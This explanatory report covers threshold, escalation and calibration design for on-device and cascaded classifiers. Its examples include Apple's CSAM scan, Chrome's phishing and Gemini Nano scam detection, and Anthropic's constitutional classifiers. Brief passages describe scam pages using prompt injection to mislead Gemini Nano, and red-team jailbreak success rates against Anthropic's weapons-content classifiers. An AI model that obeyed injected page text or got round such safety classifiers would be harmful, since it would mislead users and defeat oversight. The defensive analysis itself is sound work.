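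The calculation doesn't hold for deliberate attacks. Educated Guesswork judges Apple's procedure reasonable for accidental errors but says it doesn't work at all against an attacker who makes innocent pictures with matching hashes, since someone who can make one such picture can make 31. The second hash and the reviewers were meant to catch these pictures. They wouldn't have helped a person whose account someone else had filled with real abuse images, because every check would have correctly confirmed the match, and only a later investigation could establish who put the images there.

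Except in that last case, a wrongly flagged owner would probably have lost some privacy but kept their account, because a reviewer would have seen low-resolution copies of innocent pictures and rejected the match. The threshold controls how often this happens by accident, and the later checks protect people when the assumptions used to set it are wrong.

### People the threshold never reveals

This system would never have alerted Apple to a person with 29 known abuse images in iCloud Photos. It would also have missed someone with thousands of new images, because NeuralHash matches only known ones. A producer of abuse material could therefore have stored all of it undetected until the images were added to the database.

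In practice, someone would usually have needed more than 31 known images to pass the threshold, because the hash misses some copies. Forsyth calls the miss rate "moderate" without giving a number. If the hash recognised 80% of known images, someone with exactly 31 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the threshold. With 35 images the chance would be about one in seven, and with 50 it would be over 99%. Forsyth accordingly claims only that the system is nearly certain to catch attempts to store many known images.

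Apple chose this trade-off. It described the goal as finding "collections", and said it might lower the threshold if real-world error rates turned out lower than assumed. At the measured rate, nine matches would have been enough even for a library of 5.8 million photos. The higher threshold would have left people with between nine and 30 matching images undetected, to guard against a higher error rate than Apple had observed.

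Offenders could also have avoided the system by turning off iCloud Photos, because it processed only photos being uploaded to that service. Bhowmick and colleagues accept that a modified phone could withhold photos or send false vouchers. Their protocol protects the privacy of both sides but doesn't guarantee a correct count of matches if the user cheats.

### Repeated readings on a watch

The Apple Watch uses a similar approach. Its optical sensor checks the wearer's pulse for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that Stanford Medicine (2019) describes as a leading cause of stroke. Movement or a few stray heartbeats can make one reading look irregular, so the watch notifies the wearer only after repeated irregular readings.

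The Apple Heart Study, which tested this notification, enrolled 419,093 people and had no comparison group (Turakhia, Desai and colleagues, 2018, *Rationale and design of a large-scale, app-based study to identify cardiac arrhythmias*). Participants joined through an iPhone app and said they did not have atrial fibrillation (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019, *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*).

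WRAL TechWire reported that 2,161 participants, or 0.52%, received a notification over a median of 117 days. Stanford presented the low share as reassurance that the watch wouldn't alarm large numbers of healthy people. That share limits how many people could have received a false alarm, but it doesn't show how many of the alarms were false. The researchers checked this with patches that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a more direct measurement of heart rhythm. Only 450 participants returned patches, about one in five of those notified.

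A patch can't settle every case, because atrial fibrillation often comes and goes. Someone may have it when the watch sends the alert but have a normal rhythm while wearing the patch. The study also can't show how many cases the watch missed, because it followed up the people who received notifications. Requiring repeated readings probably makes the watch miss some short episodes, much as Apple's photo threshold would have missed small collections.

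Like burst photos, the readings can also repeat the same error, because they all come from the same heart. Repetition helps when a loose strap spoils one reading, but much less when the wearer has a different, harmless irregularity that appears in reading after reading.

False alarms are more acceptable from the watch than from the photo scan because the watch notifies only its wearer, who can ignore the notification or see a doctor. A false alarm may cause worry and an unnecessary appointment, but the watch doesn't diagnose anyone or start treatment. Apple could therefore release a feature that notified roughly one in 190 participants within four months, while it wanted the photo scan to wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion.

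### Why Apple dropped the plan

Apple announced the photo scan in August 2021 and postponed it on 3 September after widespread criticism. Fortune (2021) reported that privacy advocates, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, feared it could be used to search for other kinds of content.

Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022. It said in a statement, which Gizmodo reprinted, that it would invest further in Communication Safety instead, and that "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". According to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), Apple explained the decision more fully only the following year, after the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, pressed it to act. In a letter to the group dated 31 August 2023, Apple (2023) said it had cancelled the plan because of the danger to its users' privacy and security.

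A higher threshold would not have removed that danger. It would have made accidental exposure rarer, but every phone would still have contained software for comparing its owner's photos with a list the owner couldn't read.

Because Apple never launched the scan, nobody measured its error rate on real accounts or learned how many offenders had more than 30 matching pictures. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* no longer mentions CSAM detection.

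## Sorting cases by score into ignore, escalate and act

Apple's scan would have compared photos with a list, so each photo either matched or didn't. A classifier that looks for something new, such as a fraudulent web page nobody has seen before, gives each item a score instead. The system can then ignore the low scores, escalate the middle ones and act on the highest. A designer can calculate the two thresholds between these groups from how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

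### Two thresholds from three costs

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, a choice researchers call the reject option. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining. If *p* is the probability that the right answer is yes, the classifier should answer yes when *p* is above 1 − *c*, answer no when *p* is below *c*, and decline in between, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, it answers yes when *p* is above 80% and no when *p* is below 20%.

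This version treats both mistakes as equally bad, but a false police report does far more damage than a missed spam message. The rule therefore needs separate costs. Let *p* now be the probability that an item is guilty, *M* the cost of missing a guilty item, *A* the cost of a false accusation and *c* the cost of escalating. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the expected costs are:

- Ignore: *p* × *M*
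- Escalate: *c*
- Act alone: (1 − *p*) × *A*

Ignoring is cheaper than escalating when *p* is below *c*/*M*. Acting alone is cheaper than escalating when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*A*.

Suppose, with invented numbers in a common unit, that *M* is 200, *A* is 10,000 and *c* is 2. The system should ignore items with less than a 1% chance of being guilty, act alone on those above 99.98% and escalate the rest. For an item at 50%, the expected loss is 100 if the system ignores it, 5,000 if it acts and 2 if it escalates. Review stays worthwhile until *c* reaches about 196. Above that, the system should escalate nothing, ignore items below about 98% and act on those above it.

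The same penalties explain why a phone can blur pictures without asking anyone. If the penalty for a needless blur is 1, blurring is always better than a review, which has a penalty of 2. The phone should then blur any picture with more than about a 0.5% chance of being explicit, assuming the blur prevents the harm.

The device only has to determine which side of each threshold an item's score falls on. Even that requires scores close to true probabilities, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research in which Chow's rule did badly when the scores weren't close.

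### When a false accusation costs more

As *A* grows, the range of scores in which the classifier may act alone shrinks towards nothing:

| Cost of a false accusation | Act alone above | Flags needed to confirm it, with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.98% | 15,000 |
| 1 million | 99.9998% | 1.5 million |
| 100 million | 99.999998% | 150 million |

If *A*, the harm assigned to a false accusation, is unlimited, the threshold for acting is 100%, and the classifier can't act on any item that has some chance of being innocent. Banning the classifier from acting alone is therefore the same as using the two-threshold rule with an unlimited *A*.

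A designer can treat the harm of a false report as finite, as most people would. The last column shows how many top-scoring flags a company would have to check, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the classifier meets the threshold. Microsoft identified about 26,000 CSAM items in 2024. At that rate it would need almost 60 years to collect the 1.5 million flags in the middle row.

Even a perfect result would cover only ordinary items, not harmless pictures that an attacker has crafted to get a top score. The classifier could act on those pictures under a high but finite threshold, but not under a ban.

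### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose the reviewer wrongly clears a guilty item with probability *u* and wrongly confirms an innocent one with probability *v*. Escalating now costs *c* + *p* × *u* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *v* × *A*, and the thresholds become:

ignore below (*c* + *vA*) / ((1 − *u*)*M* + *vA*)

act alone above 1 − (*c* + *uM*) / ((1 − *v*)*A* + *uM*)

If the reviewer clears 10% of guilty items and confirms one innocent item in 1,000, the first threshold rises from 1% to 6.3%. Each innocent item sent for review now carries an expected cost of 10 from false confirmations, five times the cost of the review itself, so items scoring between 1% and 6.3% are no longer worth reviewing. The second threshold falls slightly, from 99.98% to 99.78%, because the reviewer sometimes clears a guilty item.

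A very large *A*, the harm of a false accusation, limits when the system should use a reviewer as well as when it should let the classifier act alone. If *A* is 1 million and the reviewer's error rates stay the same, the system should ignore every item that scores below about 85%. That threshold would fall back under 2% only if the reviewer confirmed no more than about one innocent item in a million. A designer who forbids the classifier to report people because false reports are so harmful therefore also has to consider how often reviewers will approve false reports.

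### When there are too few reviewers

The formula doesn't limit how many items go to review. If a team can check 10,000 items a day and 50,000 fall in the middle group, the system has to choose among them. If the classifier can't act alone, reviewing an item saves *p* × *M* − *c*, so the team should start with the highest scores and work down until it runs out of time.

*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) discusses another of Chow's results, that passing on more items reduces errors with diminishing returns. The first reviewers a company hires therefore prevent more mistakes than the last. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that suits a team of fixed size. The designer sets limits on the share of items the classifier may pass on, instead of specifying how harmful each kind of error is, such as a false accusation.

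A shortage of reviewers has a worse effect if the classifier is allowed to act alone. Suppose the team has time to review only items scoring 5% or higher. A review at that cutoff is worth 10, so the shortage in effect raises the value the formula assigns to the reviewer's time on each item from 2 to 10. This lowers the threshold for acting alone from 99.98% to 99.9%. The shortage alone would therefore raise the accepted rate of false accusations at the threshold from one in 5,000 to one in 1,000.

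Counting the loss of privacy as part of *c* has the same odd result. If a stranger's look at a private photo raises the cost of a review to 20, the system should ignore everything below 10%, which protects privacy, but it should also act alone above 99.8%. A ban on acting alone allows only the first change.

The cost of a review can also differ between items. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. A phone could then set a higher threshold for sending a family photo for review than for a public web page.

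### Cascades of models

In a model cascade, a model that uses little compute checks every item and passes some to a model that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 object detector, in which a lightweight first layer quickly rejected most negative examples and left the heavier computation for ambiguous ones.

Many cascades accept an answer from the first model that is confident enough. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) defines confidence as the highest probability the model gives to any answer. If a phone model gives a 99% probability that a picture is illegal, such a cascade would accept that answer and stop. A system that limits the phone's authority should instead use the probability that the picture is illegal. The check can end on the phone when that probability is very low, but a picture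 with a high probability has to go to a further check. Viola and Jones's detector worked this way, since its first layer could only reject candidates or pass them on.

A plain threshold is easy to add because it doesn't require retraining the models. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* notes that such thresholds have often done as well as more complicated changes to training, though researchers did not understand well why.

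The alternative to a plain threshold is learning to defer, which means training a rule to choose the cases that another model or person should handle. A threshold depends only on how unsure the first model is. Ideally, the trained rule would also be based on whether the other model or person is likely to do better.

Suppose a phone's classifier is right on 60% of both blurry night photos and medical scans, and gives both kinds similar scores. The server's model is right on 62% of the night photos and 95% of the scans. Sending 100 scans to the server would correct about 35 answers, but sending 100 night photos would correct about two. A plain threshold sends both kinds, while a rule trained on the server's past results could send only the scans.

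The trained rule adds nothing if the server's model improves on the phone's by about the same amount on every item that is difficult for the phone's model. It helps when the server's model is a specialist, or when some items are so unclear that no model can classify them.

*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) puts this into practice by training a deferral model on the confidence of both the current model and the next one. It notes that earlier cascades generally based the choice on one model. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) still takes Chow's rule as the optimum, and proves that a rule based on the ratio of two probability densities can make the same choices.

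Offenders could exploit a trained rule in a system that looks for wrongdoing. If the rule learns not to send blurry photos because the server can't classify them, and the phone can't act alone, nobody ever checks those photos. An offender could then avoid review by blurring a picture. The plain threshold wastes some reviews on items the server can't classify, but it doesn't create a category of items exempt from review.

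### Chrome's phishing classifier

A phishing page imitates a trusted site, such as a bank, to steal passwords or card numbers. Google's Chrome looks for such pages with two small models on the user's device. One examines the page's address, structure and words, and the other its appearance. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, found that Chrome regularly downloads both models and their thresholds, so Google can change how often Chrome escalates without releasing a new version of the browser.

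The code is public because Chrome is built on an open-source project called Chromium. In Chromium's *client side detection host*, the file that manages these checks, the browser first rules out pages it shouldn't classify, such as those in Incognito tabs, on private networks or on a list of trusted sites. It then runs the local models. If any score crosses its threshold, Chrome sends a request to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. Otherwise, the check normally ends and Chrome sends nothing.

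The local models trigger few requests relative to the number of pages people open. According to a comment in the code, matches with the trusted list are about 1,000 times as common as these requests.

Some requests don't depend on a score. Chrome can contact the server when a page asks to lock the keyboard, makes the phone vibrate, copies text to the clipboard or shows a credit card form, and it may skip the local models in these cases. For users who have chosen Enhanced Protection, an optional mode that shares more data with Google, the server can also check the page's address and then tell Chrome to send a request. Chrome also sends a tiny random sample of requests about trusted pages.

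According to Google's *Enhanced Protection* (2022), the request contains a small set of visual features derived from the page. Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* adds that when a page fails the phishing check, Chrome may also send the page's full address and bits of its content. With Enhanced Protection on, the request can include the chain of pages that led there and, for signed-in users, a token linked to their account. A false alarm can therefore reveal to Google that a particular person visited a particular harmless page.

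The server decides whether to show a warning. In *How visual model in client-side detection works?*, Hoang Nguyen Dai (2025) asked on the Chromium developers' mailing list whether a high visual score was enough to flag a page. Daniel Rubery replied for the developers that neither local model could produce a phishing verdict on its own. He explained that they had designed the local models to use little compute and have high recall, and relied on the server to make the warnings precise.

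Pourmohamad and colleagues write that Chrome shows the warning as soon as a local score crosses the threshold and informs the server at the same time. Rubery's reply contradicts this, and so does the current code, which shows the warning only after the server has answered. Even the server's verdict leads only to a warning, and the user can still choose to visit the page.

Chrome's client-side phishing detection was meant to have high recall, but Pourmohamad and colleagues found that it detected only 14% of the real phishing sites they tested, using versions of Chrome from September 2019 to April 2023. It consistently missed pages without a login form. The Chrome team agreed with the early findings in 2021 and was already working on improvements.

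Those tests are more than three years old, and Chrome has since added the keyboard-lock trigger, which doesn't depend on the local models' scores. They still show how much a weak first stage can miss. Google's lists of known dangerous sites catch some of the pages the browser never sends to the server, but Google takes time to add new sites. In April 2023, 10% of the researchers' test sites that didn't hide from Google's crawlers were on its blocklist within an hour, and 51% were after seven days.

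Google itself reported a more favourable result in 2022, saying that people using Enhanced Protection were phished 20–35% less than people using the standard setting. But that figure covers every feature of the mode, and people who turn on extra protection may also be more careful about what they click.

### Gemini Nano and scam pages

In May 2025 Google added a language model, Gemini Nano, to the system. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, explain that the model looks for pages that pretend the user's computer has a serious fault and then sell a useless repair or ask for remote access. They write that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so Google's crawlers often never see it. Some sites also show the crawlers a harmless page, whereas a model in the browser reads the page the victim sees.

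Certain actions trigger the scan, such as a request to lock the keyboard, which scammers use to make people feel trapped. Chrome gives Gemini Nano the text of the page and prompts it for information that might reveal a scam. The code has two fields for the answer, "brand" for the company the page claims to represent and "intent" for what the page is meant to get the visitor to do. Chrome sends both to Safe Browsing, which combines them with its existing data on the site to decide whether to warn the user.

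According to Google's release notes, Chrome 134 collected the brand and intent of pages that locked the keyboard, and Chrome 135 began to show warnings. Google could therefore examine the model's answers before any user saw a warning based on them.

Gemini Nano has even less effect on escalation than the phishing models. A low phishing score normally stops Chrome from contacting the server, but in the code Chrome sends the request whatever Gemini Nano's output is. If the model isn't available or the page has too little text, Chrome still sends the request and includes the reason for the missing output. The model only supplies evidence about pages that a simple rule has already selected.

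This limits the damage if a scammer hides instructions in the page to make the model describe it as harmless (prompt injection). The server would receive one misleading piece of evidence, but it would still receive the request and could rely on its other information. Bawa and colleagues list prompt injection among the problems they are still working on.

Only people who use Enhanced Protection send these signals to Google. Other users benefit later, when Google adds the sites it discovers to its lists. Because the model runs locally, the scan itself doesn't need to send the page's full text to Google. The code also allows a server-side model to do the scan, in which case the text presumably has to leave the device.

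### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

AI companies use cascades on their own servers too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, uses classifiers to stop people from getting Claude to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, or constitution. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four versions:

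| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

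Reading the prompt and answer together made the system harder to fool but required more computation. The third version therefore used a classifier about a third the size of the main one to check all traffic and pass on about 10% of it. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the computation because it checked every conversation.

The final version replaces it with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already produces while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 calculations for each token, or piece of text, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. They estimate that the final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the single classifier. Part of that saving came from switching to a newer main classifier, which had already cut computation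 to about a third, rather than from the cascade.

The system escalates an exchange when the probe's score crosses a simple threshold, with no trained deferral rule. The conversation is already on Anthropic's servers, so escalating it reveals nothing to another company. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated, and the probe would have been unusable if it had refused them all.

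The 0.05% includes refusals of requests that may really have been dangerous, so it isn't a false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with 0.38% for an earlier published system, but the older design in their table refused only 0.073%. The cascade's main achievement is therefore that it uses less compute, and the final version refused slightly more often than the two before it.

The evidence that it resists attacks better is also thin. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The third version's rate would have predicted between one and two, so the difference could easily be chance. No tester found a method that by itself got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find such methods for the third version, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

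The system makes the decision without a human by combining the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the second classifier 0.45. The scores are logits, a scale on which 0 means 50% and larger numbers mean higher probabilities. If the probe gives 4 (about 98% likely to be harmful) and the classifier gives −3 (about 5%), the combined score is 0.85, or about 70%. Depending on where Anthropic sets the final threshold, a very high score from the probe could outweigh a low one from the classifier.

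Combining the scores improved detection in Anthropic's tests, partly because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. It also lets the first stage's score affect the final decision more than in Chrome, where local models' scores can't produce a warning if the server's result contradicts them. Anthropic can accept this more easily because the probe runs on its own servers, where attackers can't inspect it, and because a wrong refusal denies the user an answer but doesn't close their account.

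## Making a compressed model's score usable for thresholds

The rule with two thresholds works only if the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten items that score 0.9 are actual violations. Few models are calibrated without adjustment. Developers also usually shrink a model to fit on a phone, which changes its scores, so thresholds chosen on the original model may be wrong for the shipped one.

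### Three ways to shrink a model

Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and ship 8-bit integers (INT8), which have only 256 possible values. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) gives a formula that divides each weight by a scale, rounds the result to a whole number and multiplies by the scale again. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 becomes 7 × 0.02, or 0.14. Millions of such errors together shift the score slightly. A picture whose score moves from 0.30 to 0.31 is treated as before, but one whose score moves from 0.899 to 0.901 crosses a threshold of 0.9. Scores cross in both directions, so average accuracy barely changes.

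Pruning removes weights or whole layers that contribute little to the output. This often leaves the model's top answer the same but changes its lead over the other answers. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing attention layers, the parts of a language model that relate words to each other, sometimes made calibration fluctuate much more than accuracy.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student may rank pictures much as the teacher does but be more or less confident than the teacher in its answers. Karjol and Hanna (2026) trained the same small network to detect objects on the road, once with a teacher and once without, in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*. Both versions had the same average detection score and found 48% of the objects, but 72% of the distilled version's detections were right, compared with 63% of the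 other's. The gain disappeared when they gave the teacher less influence. They call the gain a transfer of calibration, although they measured precision. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared students' confidence with their teachers' and found that students could be overconfident or underconfident, depending partly on the teacher's size.

### How many answers change

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted image classifiers to 8 bits using four tools' standard settings and counted how many answers changed. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, did the same for language models that choose from a fixed list of options. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) covers models that judge which of two texts is better.

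| Model | Compression | Answers changed | Change in accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 8-bit, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 points | Rane |
| DeiT tiny (images) | 8-bit, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 points | Rane |
| MobileNetV3 (images) | 8-bit, LiteRT | 10.68% | −2.76 points | Rane |
| Clef, 27 billion weights (text) | 4-bit | 3.20% | −0.02 points | Blagojevich and Sunderland |
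| Qwen2.5-7B (text) | 4-bit | 6.37% | +0.07 points | *The Vulnerability Window* |

In the ResNet-50 row, the conversion corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114, so accuracy hardly changed. The 4-bit Clef got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, but its net loss was only six questions out of 31,275. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal either change, though it would show the damage to MobileNetV3, a network designed for phones.

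Even without compression, restarting the server, changing the software or grouping questions differently changed up to 0.92% of the answers in Blagojevich and Sunderland's 2,400-question comparison. Compressing the model to 8 bits changed between 0.88% and 2.12% of answers, and compressing it to 4 bits changed between 3.5% and 5.8%. Compression to 4 bits therefore clearly affects the answers, but the smallest 8-bit effects are about the same size as the variation without compression.

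*The Vulnerability Window* models quantization as adding a random amount, with a typical size σ, to the gap between two options. An item at distance *m* from the boundary changes sides with probability Φ(−|*m*|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 50% at the boundary, 16% at distance σ and 2.3% at 2σ. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 89% of the changes occurred within 2σ of the boundary.

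Changes this close to a threshold matter little if the designer set the threshold by comparing the expected harm of the two actions, because that harm is about equal there. A shift that moves many scores in the same direction is worse. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence usually changed little at 4 bits, but LLaMA-2-7B's fell by 13% on a dataset of toxic language. A similar fall in a content filter would lower a message's score from 0.95 to about 0.82, well below a threshold of 0.9.

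Counting changed answers can also miss large changes in the scores. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, found that with 16-bit arithmetic, processing the same text in batches of different sizes could change its predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points, and that the predicted label changed mostly when the top two answers were nearly tied. A system that acts only on scores above 0.9 may therefore behave differently even when the most likely answer stays the same.

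### Why a good average can hide a bad tail

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far scores are from observed frequencies. The tester sorts items into bins by score and computes:

ECE = the sum over all bins of (items in the bin / all items) × |share that is guilty − average score|

Many papers, including *SupportCal* (2026), use the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose. A scanner needs the version above, which uses the probability that an item is the kind the scanner is meant to detect.

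Suppose a scanner checks a million items, with these invented results:

| Score | Items | Average score | Really guilty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 999,900 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 100 | 0.95 | 30% | 65 points |

Of the 100 items scored above 0.9, 70 are innocent, when only five would be if the scores were accurate. The ECE is still 0.0065%, which looks almost perfect, because the top bin contains too few items for its error to affect the average much.

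*BayesQ* (2025) also reports the maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, which would be 65 points here. Even that measure depends on how the items are binned. If the tester used 50 bins with equal numbers of items, the 100 high scorers would share a bin with 19,900 low scorers, and the gap would shrink to about 0.3 points. Counting the guilty items above each threshold and reporting the uncertainty is more useful. With 30 guilty items out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 40%.

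Combining different kinds of content can hide errors too. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) used 31 benchmarks to test a model that detects misbehaviour by AI systems. The model's ECE was 4.7% overall, but the median for a single benchmark was 16.8%. A photo scanner could be overconfident about medical images and underconfident about screenshots.

### Three ways to correct the scores

Temperature scaling converts each score to a logit, divides the logit by a number called the temperature, and converts the result back to a score. The software chooses the temperature that makes the correct labels most likely on a set of labelled items the developers didn't use for training. For example, a score of 0.98 has a logit of 3.89. Dividing that by a temperature of 1.67 gives 2.33, which converts back to a score of 0.91. A score of 0.5 stays the same.

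*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this simple method surprisingly effective. The method assumes that the scores are all too extreme, or all too cautious, by the same factor. It doesn't guarantee any particular error rate above a given threshold, and because it never changes the order of the scores, it can't repair a ranking that compression has damaged. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that the method improved ECE after quantization but didn't restore the answers that quantization had changed.

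Isotonic regression also starts from labelled items but assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of guilt. The software sorts the items by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever their observed rates are out of order. Suppose four groups of 1,000 items each, from lowest score to highest, contain 10, 40, 30 and 200 guilty items. The software merges the middle two because their rates are out of order, and the calibrated scores become 1%, 3.5%, 3.5% and 20%. These scores are the best non-decreasing fit to the sample, but they may fit new items poorly where there are few labels. A designer also can't place a threshold inside a merged group.

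The labelled items used for calibration must resemble those that reach the decision. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, studied a model that scored how relevant advertisements were. The score's ECE was below 2% when the model produced it, but about 8% among the ads that remained after other filters, even though the model hadn't changed. Fitting an isotonic curve to about 500,000 labelled ads from that later stage reduced the error to 3.1% in one region and 2.3% in another. In a phone-and-server cascade, the server's score could become miscalibrated in the same way if developers calibrated it on ordinary photos rather than those the phone escalates. Somani and colleagues prove that filtering on the calibrated score alone doesn't cause this problem, which arises when the filter uses extra information about the answer.

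Conformal threshold selection chooses a cutoff without turning scores into probabilities. Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, use it to choose sets of likely labels, but the same calculation can limit false positives. The developer scores *n* innocent items, chooses the highest acceptable false positive rate α, and calculates:

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

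The cutoff is the *k*-th lowest score, and the system flags anything above it. With 999 innocent items and α = 1%, *k* is 990. The chance of flagging a new innocent item is then at most 1%, however poorly calibrated the model is.

This guarantee requires the developer to finalise the model before looking at these items. It also requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping test items with new ones wouldn't change the statistics. The guarantee holds only on average over possible test samples, so an unlucky sample can give a cutoff that flags more than 1%. It doesn't guarantee good recall either, since a damaged scanner could meet its false positive limit while missing most of the items it should flag. Similarly, Shihab and colleagues' conformal method kept 90% coverage after they removed half the weights from a language model, but on one task with 14 possible labels it had to return about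 ten on average.

The guarantee covers the false positive rate, not precision. For precision, *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes conformal selection, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. This method also assumes exchangeability.

### Calibrating the model that ships

Developers should do all this on the compressed model, using the software and chips that customers will have. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) fitted temperatures to BioMistral, a medical language model. With one prompt format, the best temperature was 1.67 at 8 bits and 1.44 at 4 bits. These temperatures change a yes-or-no score of 0.98 to 0.91 and 0.94 respectively, and only the second exceeds a threshold of 0.92. The difference isn't universal, since a second model needed the same temperature at both precisions with that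 format. The paper also gives no confidence intervals for the temperatures.

The same compressed file can give different answers on different chips. Shin's *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) ran one 8-bit ResNet-50 on several processors. A Raspberry Pi 5 and a desktop computer agreed on 958 of 1,000 images, while two processors that used the same integer arithmetic routine agreed on all of them. The 32-bit version gave the same answers on every pair Shin tested. One Qualcomm chip did not apply the file's rounding scales, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without an error message.

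Rebuilding a compressed model can also change its outputs. Conversion tools run a few hundred sample images through the network to choose the rounding scales. Rane built two ResNet-50 models with the same tool but different sets of 256 images, and they disagreed on 3.44% of the test images. He ran the phone software on ordinary computer processors, so the rates on real phones may differ.

The phone's camera also affects the score. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) found that 14–17% of images got different classifications across phone models, and that image processing and compression formats caused much of the difference. Calibration photos should therefore go through the phone's own image software.

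Rane also tested a quick check for new builds. He chose the 200 images on which the original model's top two answers were closest, then flagged any conversion that changed at least one of those answers. The check caught all 40 image-model conversions that changed at least 0.5% of answers on the full test set, and flagged none of the 27 exact ones. For a scanner, the developer could choose test pictures that score near each threshold. If those scores change, the new build needs a full recalibration.

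### When guilty items are rarer than in the test data

A developer usually needs a test set with far more guilty items than people's phones contain. Suppose 1% of the test items are guilty and a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated on that set, but only 1 in 100,000 items on phones is guilty. The correction uses odds, the chance of guilt divided by the chance of innocence:

field odds = score odds × (field base-rate odds / test base-rate odds)

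A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The base-rate odds are 1/99,999 on phones and 1/99 in the test set, so the item's odds on phones are 9 × 99 / 99,999, or about 0.0089. That gives it about a 0.9% chance of belonging to the target class, not 90%. To reach a 90% chance on phones, it would need a score of about 0.9999 on the original scale.

The formula assumes label shift, which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) defines as a change in the share of each class but not in what the items within each class look like. If the phones also contain kinds of innocent pictures that the test set lacked, the correction will be wrong.

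Methods for estimating the new base rate from unlabelled scores are fragile when targets are rare. If the false positive rate is 1 in 10,000 and the base rate is 1 in 100,000, a 10% error in the assumed false positive rate is as large as the base rate. *Just Ask Jev* tried such a correction on much more common targets, and it made the results worse. Using ten labelled items to choose a threshold improved the results.

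### Three million innocent pictures

Developers who claim a very low false positive rate need a very large test. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false flags among *n* independent innocent items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of one in a million and 3 million items, that chance is just under 5%. A test with no false flags in 3 million items therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. The same claim requires about 4.7 million items if the test produces one false flag, and about 7.8 million if it produces three.

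Apple's test of its photo hash was large enough to support a claim of this kind, but most academic tests are much too small. Finding no changed answers among Rane's 7,854 images only shows that the rate of them is below about 0.04%.

Conformal selection also needs a large sample, at least 999,999 innocent items to give a usable cutoff for a false positive limit of one in a million. With exactly that many, the cutoff is the highest innocent score, and there is still about a 37% chance that the actual false positive rate exceeds the limit. With 3 million items, using the highest innocent score as the cutoff reduces that chance to 5%.

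Computing time is a minor obstacle. Shin's Raspberry Pi took 79 milliseconds per image with the 8-bit ResNet-50, so it could process 3 million in under three days. Reviewers need to check only the flagged items, because an unflagged item can't be a false positive. The hard part is collecting 3 million varied pictures that resemble what people keep on their phones. If they include long bursts of near-identical photos, the test is effectively much smaller. The developer can reuse the set for each chip and version, but it is no longer an independent test once someone has used it to choose the threshold.

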